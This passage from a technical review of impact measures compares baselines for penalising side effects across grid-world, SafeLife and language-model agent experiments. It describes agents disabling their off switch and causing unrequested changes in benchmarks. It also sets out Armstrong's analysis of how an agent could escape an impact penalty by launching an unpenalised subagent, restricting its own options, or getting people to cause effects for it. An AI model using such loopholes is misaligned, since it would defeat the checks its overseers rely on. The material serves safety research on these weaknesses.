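Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. The last combination penalises only irreversible changes, so a designer who also wants to discourage damage that is reversible but slow to repair would need the stepwise baseline.

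They had no stepwise result for the off switch, because their method of calculating inaction rollouts assumes a world without chance, and the off-switch world involves chance. They referred readers to Turner and colleagues' results instead. They also noted that the off-switch results depend on how the world represents an interruption. In another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues, the difference between counting losses and counting any change did not appear.

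### Limits of the comparison

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. The sushi and vase worlds therefore mainly test whether a penalty creates a new problem. Of the three worlds with results for every baseline, only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do, and the choice of baseline made no difference there. These results are good evidence that a bad baseline can make a well-behaved agent behave badly, but they are not evidence that a good baseline can stop an agent from causing harm.

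The failures in the table are more informative than the passes because the researchers could pick the best of eight values of the weight λ afterwards. A score of 0 means that none of the eight produced the desired behaviour. A pass means only that at least one did, possibly a different one in each world, and a designer who has to set λ without a hidden performance score might not find it.

The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op, so the experiment doesn't show how much prediction error each baseline can tolerate.

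Each world tests for one fault that the researchers already knew about. They called avoiding these faults a "bare minimum" for a safe and useful agent, and said there may be other bad incentives they had not considered. None of the worlds resembles the house with the open door, and a test of that kind would probably have favoured the initial inaction baseline.

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues changed their view and recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode instead of restarting it at every step. They argued for this from the open-door example rather than from new results. None of the five worlds in the paper's main experiments tests that example.

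### Changing only the baseline

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) isolated the baseline better by changing one AUP design choice at a time. The three agents in the table below differ only in their baseline. Each planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. All used the same penalty weight, λ = 0.67, in every world rather than one tuned to each test. An agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points from a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

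| World | What the agent should avoid | Stepwise inaction | Starting state | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling its off switch | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet that is moving towards a person | Pass | Fail | Pass |

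Only the stepwise baseline passed every test. An agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person, and all three baselines prevented both. As in the box world, the choice of baseline made no difference to ordinary damage.

With the stepwise baseline and this penalty weight, the agent left the off switch alone only if it had both rollouts and a penalty on any change. A version of AUP that compared the action with a no-op for only one step, without a rollout, disabled the switch. So did a version with rollouts that penalized only losses.

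Relative reachability failed the Correction and Offset tests in this experiment, but the version tested used the initial inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on any change. Krakovna and colleagues' results support that expectation for interference, offsetting and the box. The result for the off switch is still unknown because they could not test that combination.

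The two groups also got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent left the off switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' test, an AUP agent with the same baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. The penalty weight may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues could choose a weight as high as 300 for that world. But the two groups also scaled their penalties differently, so the published results don't show whether the weight is the cause.

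### Adding a baseline to a reward for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments tested their extra reward for keeping future tasks achievable, both with and without a baseline.

Adding the baseline reduced the agent's interference with the sushi from once per episode to zero. With or without the baseline, the agent avoided side effects in a room with a vase, a room with a box, and a puzzle where it collects two coins and can jam boxes against walls on the way. An agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to the starting state did no better in the box room or the puzzle than an agent with no extra reward. In the puzzle, collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent had already lost that reward and had no reason to be careful with the boxes.

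The researchers then replaced the exact calculation with a neural network, because the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three coins. Adding the baseline, which was meant to stop interference, cut it from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. It did not change the number of side effects in any of the other worlds. In the three-coin puzzle, for example, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode with or without the baseline, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

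These experiments avoid two of the weaknesses of the 2019 comparison. The agent learned the effect of a no-op from its own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model. The researchers also set the weight of the extra reward without looking at side effects, by choosing the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. For the neural network, they required only 90% of the full task reward. A designer could follow this rule outside a laboratory, provided the consequences of failing at the task are mild enough to allow some trial and error.

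### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. It compared AUP, which uses the stepwise baseline, with a penalty on the number of cells that differ from the starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built SafeLife, had tried such a penalty and found that it produced safe behaviour only in limited cases.

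AUP did not need a model of the environment here. A neural network learned to estimate how well the agent could pursue a single auxiliary goal after each action, including the no-op. The goal came from another network, which had learned to compress images of the board into one number. The agents trained for about 5 million steps on most tasks, and the researchers tuned the settings on the easiest task before using them on all four.

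The researchers scored side effects as SafeLife does, by comparing the final green patterns with an inaction baseline. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, and the starting state penalty with AUP.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Starting state penalty, compared with AUP |
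|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns near random spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The first three tasks take place on static boards, where nothing changes until the agent disturbs it. The starting state and initial inaction baselines are therefore the same, and the starting state penalty predictably did well on side effects because it came very close to measuring what the researchers were scoring. In the fourth task, spawners keep creating new cells at random, and the starting state penalty penalised the agent for these as if it had created them. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This is the clearest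 evidence from a larger environment that the starting state baseline fails when the world changes independently of the agent.

The experiment does not isolate the baseline, however, because the two penalties also use different deviation measures. AUP barely penalises an agent for pushing a crate that it could push back, while a count of changed cells penalises it in full. Turner and colleagues think this is why the starting-state penalty earned less reward. A fairer test would have given AUP a starting-state baseline, as the 2019 experiments did.

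AUP's results also vary with the boards. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as an agent with no penalty, rather than 28% as many, and earned 98% as much reward. The researchers tested each agent on the boards it had trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more boards, but AUP always caused fewer than the agent with no penalty. When the researchers raised the final penalty weight above 0.5, the AUP agent eventually stopped moving.

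SafeLife's scoring also depends on a choice of baseline. An agent scores worse if it saves a green pattern that would have died out naturally than if it lets the pattern die. The benchmark doesn't measure whether such a rescue is good or bad, so it can't show which baseline handles rescues best.

### Tests of language-model agents

More recent benchmarks give language-model agents ordinary tasks and count the unrequested changes the agents make. These benchmarks score behaviour after the agent has acted and do not train it with a penalty, so the reference point affects the agent's score but not its incentives.

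*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that can run commands on a computer. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. Each task comes with one program that checks whether the agent succeeded and another that checks for one specific harm. The reference point is therefore an expected end state, but only for the part of the computer that the second program examines. If the agent deletes some other file, that program does not count it as harm.

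Four recent agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the 150 tasks on average, and in 58% of all tasks they both completed the task and caused the harm. To build the benchmark, a language model rewrote existing tasks, often several times, until a weaker agent completed the task and caused the harm. Chen and colleagues then kept the tasks that other models rated highest. The result shows that tasks which led weaker agents to cause harm can also lead stronger ones to do so, but it does not estimate how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

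*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a study of 11 models on office tasks, uses a list of permitted changes as its reference point. If the user asks to cancel one meeting and the agent also cancels the whole series, the second cancellation counts as a violation. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone, but 22.1% when it was part of something larger, such as a recurring series or an email thread.

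These two benchmarks would treat offsetting differently. If an agent deletes a file and restores it before finishing, a test that checks every change counts the deletion, but a test of the final state doesn't. Testing the final state suits cases like closing a door that the agent had to open. Checking every change catches damage that someone may have noticed or acted on before the agent repaired it, such as a cancelled meeting.

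*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a human judgment about which changes matter. Nine language models drive tractors on a simulated farm to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it (no extra fuel), swerve around it (usually 2 units of fuel) or leave the pasture (more fuel than swerving). The main measure is how often the model drives over animals. The tractors can also flatten hay bales, but the researchers record these separately and do not treat them as victims.

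When the instructions didn't mention morality, every model drove over at least 84% of the animals it met. The rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini when the instructions listed morality as one of the things the crew would be scored on. The models understood the controls, since they all avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor.

HarvestBench has no inaction baseline, and adding one would change the results. If a model gives an invalid reply, the tractor continues and runs over the animal. A stepwise baseline that treated an invalid reply as the no-op would give no penalty for the death, because the animal would have died by default. A rule that penalised any change from that baseline would even penalise the model for swerving. With an initial inaction baseline, the tractor would never have left the barn, and the death would count in full.

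A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares the starting state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction baselines on language-model agents. The closest result is in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where about half of the runs with violations included a violation visible outside the workspace, so counting only those runs would roughly halve the violation rate. A proper comparison would need a workspace that other people keep changing while the agent works. In the office benchmark, only the agent changes anything, so each agent would get the same score under the starting state and initial inaction baselines.

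## How an agent's own actions can shift its baseline

In the grid worlds used in these experiments, the agent could not delegate its task to another system or restrict what it could do later. A more capable agent might do either, and both can lower its penalty without reducing its effect on the world. How much they lower it depends on whether the baseline includes the agent's past actions and on what the deviation measure counts.

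### Fixed baselines and moving ones

The table shows the state each baseline uses at step t. As before, T∅ moves the world forward by one step while the agent does nothing.

| Baseline | State at step t | Can the agent's earlier actions change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | No |
| Initial inaction | T∅ᵗ(s₀) | No |
| Stepwise inaction | T∅(sₜ₋₁) | Yes |
| Current state | sₜ₋₁ | Yes |

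The *current state baseline* is sₜ₋₁, the state of the world just before the agent's latest action. The stepwise baseline also starts from sₜ₋₁, which the agent helped to create. The two fixed baselines depend only on s₀ and on how the world runs without the agent.

Krakovna's proposal to restart the inaction baseline at each task reward falls in between. The agent's actions between rewards don't change the current baseline, but they affect when the agent earns its next reward and what state the world is in then, and the next baseline starts from that state.

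### Why the stepwise penalty vanishes

In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong published a series of posts about what he calls *subagents*. A subagent is a second system that the agent starts and that pursues the same task reward without being subject to the penalty. One of the posts, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, shows that a subagent completely undermines any impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline.

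The argument follows from the definition. If the agent's latest action was the no-op, the actual state is

sₜ = T∅(sₜ₋₁)

The stepwise baseline is what would have happened had the agent taken the no-op, so

bₜ = T∅(sₜ₋₁)

The two states are identical, and every deviation measure in use gives zero for identical states, so the penalty is zero. T∅ covers everything in the world apart from the agent's own actions, including whatever a subagent does during that step. The subagent's effects therefore appear in both states and cancel out.

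An agent that launches a subagent at step k and does nothing afterwards has a total penalty of

λ · [ d(s₁, b₁) + … + d(sₖ, bₖ) ]

however long the subagent keeps running. Suppose the agent acts for 5 steps, with a penalty of 2 points each, and then stands idle for 95 steps while the subagent works. It loses 10 points in all. If it had done the same work itself at 2 points per step, it would have lost 200.

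Without randomness, inaction rollouts don't change the penalty for the idle steps, because both rollouts start in the same state and follow the same policy, so they are identical. The rollouts can only add to the penalty for the launch. If the environment is random and the measure compares two separate random draws, even an idle agent can get a penalty, but Armstrong points out that this penalty partly measures how random the environment is.

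A subagent poses a more serious form of the problem of the vase dropped from a high-rise building. The vase does one kind of damage and then lies still, while a subagent keeps responding to what happens and pursuing the task. The original agent still receives the task reward if that reward depends on the state of the world and not on who produced it.

When the default is a policy other than inaction, a stepwise penalty is likewise zero whenever the agent does what that policy would do. In Overman and Bayati's system for language-model agents, the penalty is zero whenever the system takes the designated baseline action, such as deferring to a person. Their guarantee on the rate of harm holds only if that action never causes a loss. Deferring may no longer meet that condition if something the system started earlier is still doing damage.

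### The current state as a baseline

The current state baseline also moves with the agent, but standing idle does not automatically bring its penalty to zero. The penalty for a no-op is

λ · d(T∅(sₜ₋₁), sₜ₋₁)

which is zero only if the step makes no difference that the deviation measure can detect. If a subagent rearranges the world while the agent stands still, a measure that tracks the world's contents registers the rearrangement at every step.

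The current state baseline also registers every other change. When the diner eats the sushi, the dish disappears between one step and the next, so the agent has the same reason to take the sushi off the belt as with the starting state baseline. But the agent loses points for the missing dish only once, rather than at every later step as it does with the starting state baseline.

The more serious difficulty, which Turner raised in the discussion under Vika Krakovna's post, is that an agent would get a very large penalty for letting itself be switched off.

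In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, staying on is worth 250 and being off is worth 0, so accepting shutdown gives a deviation of 250 and preventing it gives 0. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that is switched off because it does nothing receives no penalty for that step, since the shutdown is part of the default.

### What a fixed baseline still misses

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent can't erase its penalty by standing idle, because the baseline world never contains the subagent or its effects, however long ago the agent launched it. But the deviation measure also has to detect the difference, and many measures assess only the agent. Armstrong calls such measures *indexical* because their definitions refer to the agent itself. Relative reachability is indexical because it depends on which states *this agent* could reach, and AUP is indexical because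 it depends on how much reward *this agent* could collect.

He uses a toy world to show what can go wrong. The agent gets its task reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and any robot that touches one permanently gains the ability to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so the agent's value on that goal depends on how close it is to a glowing square.

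On its own, the agent behaves as the designer hoped. It starts two moves from the nearest glowing square, and if the penalty is heavy enough, it zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from one. It reaches the blue button without gaining the ability to teleport. With a subagent, the original agent can stand still while the subagent touches a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The original agent is still two moves from a glowing square, so its value on the auxiliary goal is the same as in the baseline and the penalty is zero.

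A simpler case shows the size of the gap. Suppose the auxiliary goal is worth 1 point at a target, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is ten steps away. The agent's value for that goal is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The agent then launches a second system that ends up one step from the target. The agent is still ten steps away, so its value is unchanged and the measured change is zero. The second system could collect 0.9, so a measure that covered both systems together would show a gain of 0.551.

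This result depends on the agent giving up some control. If the second system obeyed orders, the agent's best plan for the auxiliary goal would be to order it onto the target. The order and the move would take one step each, so the agent's value would rise to 0.81 and the measure would register most of the change. If the goal counts anyone who reaches the target, the result also depends on the second system not going there. If it did, the agent's best plan would be to wait, its value would rise to 0.9, and the penalty would return.

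The subagent is therefore still partly constrained. A rule that stopped the agent from *being able* to do something becomes, for the subagent, a rule against *doing* it. In the corridor, neither may press the red button, but the subagent may gain the ability to teleport, which the agent may not. The weaker rule is a poor substitute if the penalty was meant to limit power.

### Gains and losses

The effect on gains differs from the effect on losses, and Armstrong has a short proof of the difference. Let V_A be the most that the agent could achieve on an auxiliary goal, given how the subagent would respond to it. Let V_P be the most that the pair could achieve if both of them pursued that goal. Whatever would happen under the agent's best plan is also open to the pair, so

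V_P ≥ V_A

Now compare both with the baseline value V_B, which is fixed. For a rule that penalises only gains,

max(V_A − V_B, 0) ≤ max(V_P − V_B, 0)

so the measured gain can be smaller than the gain the pair has really made. For a rule that penalises only losses, the inequality reverses:

max(V_B − V_A, 0) ≥ max(V_B − V_P, 0)

The measured loss is at least as large as the pair's real loss, so keeping the agent's penalty small also limits how much ability the pair can lose.

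Armstrong illustrates the limit on losses with a version of the toy world that has only one set of legs. If the agent gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer walk to the red button, so its value falls and it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty if the subagent still obeys orders, because it can then order the subagent to press the button. But in that case the agent and subagent together can still get the button pressed, so the limit on losses has achieved its purpose.

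Measures that refer to the world rather than the agent avoid the problem with gains. Armstrong's example is the penalty he and Levinstein proposed in 2017, which is based on a long list of facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka. If a subagent changes one of these facts, the world differs from the initial inaction baseline as much as if the agent had changed it. Armstrong adds that this holds whether the subagent is independent or an extension of the agent.

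Such a measure detects only changes in the facts on its list, so a subagent could become very powerful before any of them changed. Armstrong and Levinstein made their list very long so that any expansion by the AI would affect something on it. Armstrong later called a list that long excessive, since it would probably leave the agent unable to do anything.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) summarizes the results. The table gives his conclusions on whether each type of penalty still constrains an agent that has a subagent.

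| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world's variables | No | Yes |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | No | Yes |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | No | Mostly not |

The proof about gains and losses uses only the fact that V_B is fixed, so it also applies to the starting state baseline.

Standard relative reachability counts only losses, so it remains effective with a fixed baseline. AUP counts any change, and it still stops the agent from losing ability but mostly fails to stop it from gaining ability. Armstrong thinks this undermines the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to keep an agent's power low, whereas relative reachability is meant to keep enough states within reach. A commenter replied that the two measures formally have the same problem, but that it matters less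 in practice for relative reachability because that measure is meant to keep the agent's abilities high.

However, this does not make relative reachability the safer design. A subagent leaves intact the rule that penalises only losses, but that rule did not stop agents with the initial inaction baseline from disabling their off switch. The subagent weakens the penalty on gains, which had protected the switch.

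These results come from proofs and examples on paper. Armstrong did not train an agent to see whether it would find the loophole. He admits that a large set of auxiliary goals imposes many constraints at once, and that building something useful will probably affect at least a few of them. He still expects a capable agent to manage, because it also has far more actions to choose from and only needs a penalty lower than the one for doing the task directly, not a penalty of zero.

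Flo, who summarised Armstrong's post on the teleporting example for a newsletter, raised a doubt about this. If an agent can make subagents, its ability to pursue any goal may come mostly from the subagents it could still make. Building one powerful, general system might use up that ability for every auxiliary goal, and the resulting penalty could be large enough to prevent the agent from building it. That depends on how scarce the materials are, which the toy world doesn't specify.

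Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in impact measurement. He later tried using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary goal, so that the penalty would directly target becoming better able to do the task. This rules out cases where the agent gains power over its task without changing its score on some unrelated goal. But a critic objected that a measure with no other goals can't prevent side effects even in principle. The measure is also still indexical, meaning it covers what the agent itself could do but not what another system could do.

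### Whether rollouts can charge for the launch

In a comment on Armstrong's post about the stepwise baseline, Krakovna replied that she saw the subagent as another case of a delayed effect. A stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so she thought only the version with rollouts was worth discussing. Rollouts let the measure compare the future predicted after the action with the future predicted after inaction. If the action launches a subagent, everything the subagent would go on to do appears only in the first.

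Krakovna gave two reasons why the rollouts detect nothing in the toy world. The auxiliary goal rewards only the agent for pressing the red button, and the subagent never goes there. If the goal rewarded anyone for pressing the button and the subagent went to it, the launch would incur a penalty. So she thought an agent could avoid the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, which a designer can make difficult by choosing the goals well. For example, one goal could give a reward in every state except the state before the launch. In a world where nothing else changes, a rollout without the subagent stays in that state and gets no reward, while a rollout with the subagent soon leaves it and gets the reward.

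Armstrong, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, made two objections. First, a designer can't single out the state before the launch without identifying what counts as a subagent, which he regards as an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Second, he argued that penalizing the launch works only if that penalty is larger than the penalty for the agent's other options. After the launch the penalty is zero, and a subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals much more finely than a simpler action can, so launching one might incur a smaller penalty than almost any other way of doing the task.

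Krakovna disagreed with the objection about identification, arguing that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, which is known, and needn't tell the other states apart. This works where the world would otherwise stay still. In a changing world, both futures leave the starting state immediately, so the goal in her example would no longer separate them.

She agreed that the comparison between options matters, and gave a reason why launching might score better. An agent that stays idle after the launch has in effect replaced the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at the launch. On the winding road, where a no-op leads to a crash, this greatly reduces the penalty. With the figures used earlier, the agent loses about 6 points for steering round each bend, or 120 points over 20 bends. If the car has an autopilot, switching it on at the first bend also loses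 about 6 points, because it keeps the car on the road where a no-op would have wrecked it. From then on the no-op is safe, so the agent does nothing at each bend and the penalty is zero. The total falls from about 120 points to about 6, although the car follows the same road.

Switching on an autopilot is harmless, but the agent would have the same incentive to hand control to a system that drove badly. Krakovna described the repeated penalty for steering as a general flaw in inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

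Armstrong agreed that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline from the moment of the launch, but concluded that the inaction baseline's weaknesses then apply too. If the deviation measure is indexical, limits on the subagent's power again become limits only on what it does. The rollout must also match how the agent actually behaves after the launch. Otherwise, the subagent may act one way in the predicted future and another way in the real one, and Armstrong argues that the penalty could then fail completely. An inaction rollout matches if the agent does stand idle. A rollout based on the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would match by definition.

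### Agents that restrict their own options

A subagent is the clearest case of a more general problem. An indexical penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past a target without becoming able to reach it quickly.

Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) gives an example in which a robot walks to a blue button, and AUP's only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red one. Suppose the blue button is eight squares to the east and the red button is three squares south of the halfway point. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it, and ends seven steps away again. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the deviation is the change in the value of the auxiliary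 goal.

With the stepwise baseline, the walk towards the halfway point raises this value from 0.9⁷ to 0.9³, a total change of 0.251. The second half of the walk lowers it by the same amount, so the deviations for the whole walk add up to about 0.50.

Suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for 12 turns, without using up a turn. The fastest it could then reach the red button is 15 turns, by waiting above it until the block ends and then taking three steps. The value of the auxiliary goal falls from 0.478 to 0.206, so the block adds a one-time deviation of 0.27. During the walk, the robot always has time to get back above the red button before the block ends, so a step east has the same effect on this value as standing still, and the walk adds no further deviation. The robot takes the same path and reaches the blue button at the same time, but its total deviation is 0.27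 instead of 0.50.

Armstrong calls such an agent *time-inconsistent*, because it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. This is a fault because another party could exploit it by charging the agent for restrictions that bring it no real benefit. People also give things up to restrict themselves, as when someone trying to quit smoking throws away their cigarettes, but they do it to prevent something they might otherwise do. The robot would not have gone south anyway, and it gives up reward to remove that option only because the penalty counts it.

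Armstrong's post argues that the stepwise, inaction and initial state baselines all share this flaw. He first presented the argument, under Krakovna's post, as a flaw in the stepwise baseline, and his post still opens with that claim, although its current title names the other two instead. Either fixed baseline compares the robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button, so the deviations over the same walk add up to about 0.94. If the robot could make itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven steps, a penalty on gains would fall to zero.

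In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the cause to the deviation measure. An indexical penalty depends on the set of actions available to the agent, because it measures what the agent could achieve by making the best use of them. A penalty that depends only on the actual and baseline states is an ordinary reward function, whichever of the three baselines is used. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward function has no reason to limit its own future actions.

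He noted, however, that a designer could describe the block on moving south as part of the state of the world, as if the robot had entered a state where the action "south" does nothing. The penalty would then depend only on states, and the robot would formally be time-consistent. It would still choose to enter that state, so its behaviour would be the same.

A commenter on the post pointed out that self-restriction is sometimes desirable. An agent that needs more power for its task might gain it in a narrow, specialised form to keep the penalty low, which is what an impact measure is supposed to encourage. For example, a robot that locks its wheels to a track is less able to cause damage elsewhere. Self-restriction is a problem when it lowers the robot's measured ability without changing its actual effect on the world, as it does on the walk to the blue button.

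### Effects that pass through people

People also change the world after an agent acts, often because of what it did. If the agent is penalized for people's reactions, it has a reason to prevent them, which Turner called *clinginess*. If it isn't, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the effects it wants, which he called *scapegoating*. He thought the tradeoff between the two might be fundamental.

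The initial inaction baseline leads to clinginess. Suppose an agent finds a cure for cancer. If it tells anyone, doctors will treat millions of patients who would have gone untreated in the baseline world, and each recovery adds to the agent's impact penalty. The penalty is much lower if the agent keeps the cure secret.

The stepwise baseline without rollouts removes that incentive. Telling a doctor changes little within one step, and the treatments that follow become part of the default. But harmful reactions become part of the default too. If an agent sends a message that persuades someone to smash a vase an hour later, the vase breaks whether or not the agent acts at that moment, so the breakage adds nothing to the penalty. As with a subagent, only the action that set events in motion can be penalized.

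Rollouts would penalize the agent for the vase when it sends the message, provided its model predicts the person's reaction. They would also penalize it for every patient the cure would save, which again gives it a reason for secrecy. Rollouts therefore shift the stepwise baseline from scapegoating towards clinginess, to a degree that depends on how well the agent predicts people.

Turner looked for a rule that would assign each effect to whoever was responsible for it. In one of his examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. Suppose the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing and the person acted as before. The vase would be out of the person's reach and would survive, so the agent is blamed for the person's decision. To fix this, Turner compared plans one step at a time, with the person reacting to whatever the agent had done so far.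 The agent is then no longer blamed for the person's choice, but it also escapes blame if it manipulated the person into making it. He found no way to distinguish an agent that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint from one whose action merely precedes the person's decision, unless the designer judges which kinds of influence are acceptable.

A commenter on Turner's proposal was less sure that responsibility for reactions leads to clinginess. They reasoned that holding people in place is itself a large change, so a measure that counts people's reactions might instead encourage the agent to avoid influencing them more than necessary. The commenter thought the real choice might be between permitting offsetting, as the initial inaction baseline does, and permitting manipulation, as the stepwise baseline does.

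People's reactions also complicate any attempt to close the subagent loophole. One repair would be to count what every other system in the world could achieve, as well as what the agent could, but the measure can't distinguish a subagent from a person. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that an agent with that penalty would have an incentive to stop the people around it from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

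## How developers choose baselines, and how they can shift them

People decide most of what an agent's baseline contains before the agent first acts, and they can change it afterwards. Designers make these choices when they train a system, and companies and regulators make similar choices when they decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

### Defining inaction and the start of the episode

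Suppose a system controls a valve in a chemical plant. The designer could define the no-op as holding the valve at its last setting or as closing it. The valve leaks 10 litres an hour at its last setting, none when closed, and 8 under the system's control. If the baseline is holding the last setting, the system prevents 2 litres of leakage an hour, and a rule that penalises only losses would not penalise it. If the baseline is closing the valve, the system causes 8 litres of leakage an hour.

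The starting state and initial inaction baselines both depend on when the episode starts. Suppose an office assistant wrongly archives 5 of a company's 100 folders every day. If the whole year is one episode, the initial inaction baseline still has all 100 folders at the end of day ten, so the deviation is 50 folders. If a new episode starts each morning, the baseline on day ten already lacks the 45 folders archived earlier, so the deviation is only 5. The agent can't alter either baseline, but the designer can by changing when episodes start. The designer may do this unintentionally, for example if a new episode begins whenever a user opens a new conversation.

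### Replacing the reference policy

Developers of language models often penalise a model for departing from a reference policy, and some replace that policy partway through training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the practice for models that learn to reason through long training runs. As training goes on, the penalty makes up a growing share of the objective and the updates to the model shrink, so the researchers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes the same technique in ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training. According to the survey, standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

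In the example of the assistant that tidies folders, one stage of training raised the chance of deleting without asking from 10% to 69%. If the developer makes that trained model the new reference and trains again with the same reward, the odds of deleting rise by another factor of e³, or about 20, because deleting earns 3 points more than asking and λ is 1.

| Stage | Chance of deleting without asking | Divergence from that stage's reference, in nats | Divergence from the original policy, in nats |
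|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10% | – | 0 |
| First | 69% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 98% | 0.28 | 2.15 |
| Third | 99.9% | 0.02 | 2.29 |

By the third stage the penalty has almost disappeared, because the developer is comparing the model with a near-copy of itself. In general, if every stage reaches its best policy, the chance of an action after K stages is proportional to

ρ(a) × e^(K · reward/λ)

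where ρ is the original policy. Training for K stages therefore has the same result as training once with the penalty weight divided by K. A developer who reports only λ leaves out half of what determines how strong the penalty was.

A firm limit on each stage's divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the original policy chooses a particular action once in a million cases, and no stage may diverge from its reference by more than 1 nat. The first stage can raise the chance of that action to about 9.5%, the second can raise it to about 68%, and the third can make it certain with a divergence of only 0.4 nats. The three divergences total less than 3 nats, but the final policy diverges from the original by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If every stage's divergence had been measured from the original policy, the chance could never have passed 9.5%.

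KL divergence allows this because, unlike ordinary distance, the divergence between the original and final policies can be larger than the sum of the divergences at each stage. How far the final policy can end up from the original depends on how rare the action was at first, which a limit on each stage does not control.

Even a proof that refers back to the starting model can give a bound that weakens as training continues. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves one for its own training method, in which, after n updates,

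divergence from the starting model ≤ n · (largest reward)/λ

With a largest reward of 1 and λ = 0.5, the upper bound on the divergence is 2 nats after one update and 200 nats after 100 updates. The actual divergence may be far smaller.

Replacing the reference makes sense for the penalty's purpose in *Scaling Up RL*, which is to keep training stable, preserve variety in the model's answers and stop the model from fitting misleading rewards. It makes less sense if the penalty is meant to keep the model close to behaviour that people trust. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, for example, limits how much worse a trained policy can be than its reference, but after a swap the reference may itself have begun to exploit the reward. Developers would also have to check, for each new reference, that the written reward and the true reward are correlated.

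A fixed reference policy resembles the initial inaction baseline, because everything training has changed so far still counts. A reference that the developer keeps replacing resembles the stepwise baseline, because earlier changes become part of the default. The papers on replacing references don't make this comparison, and it is only an analogy, because these references are used to measure changes in behaviour, not in the world.

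### Marginal risk and the control group

People often judge the danger of a finished model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what already exists without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

This has the same form as an impact measure with an inaction baseline, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic draws this parallel in its safety framework. Someone has to define "without the model", and the result can depend on that definition.

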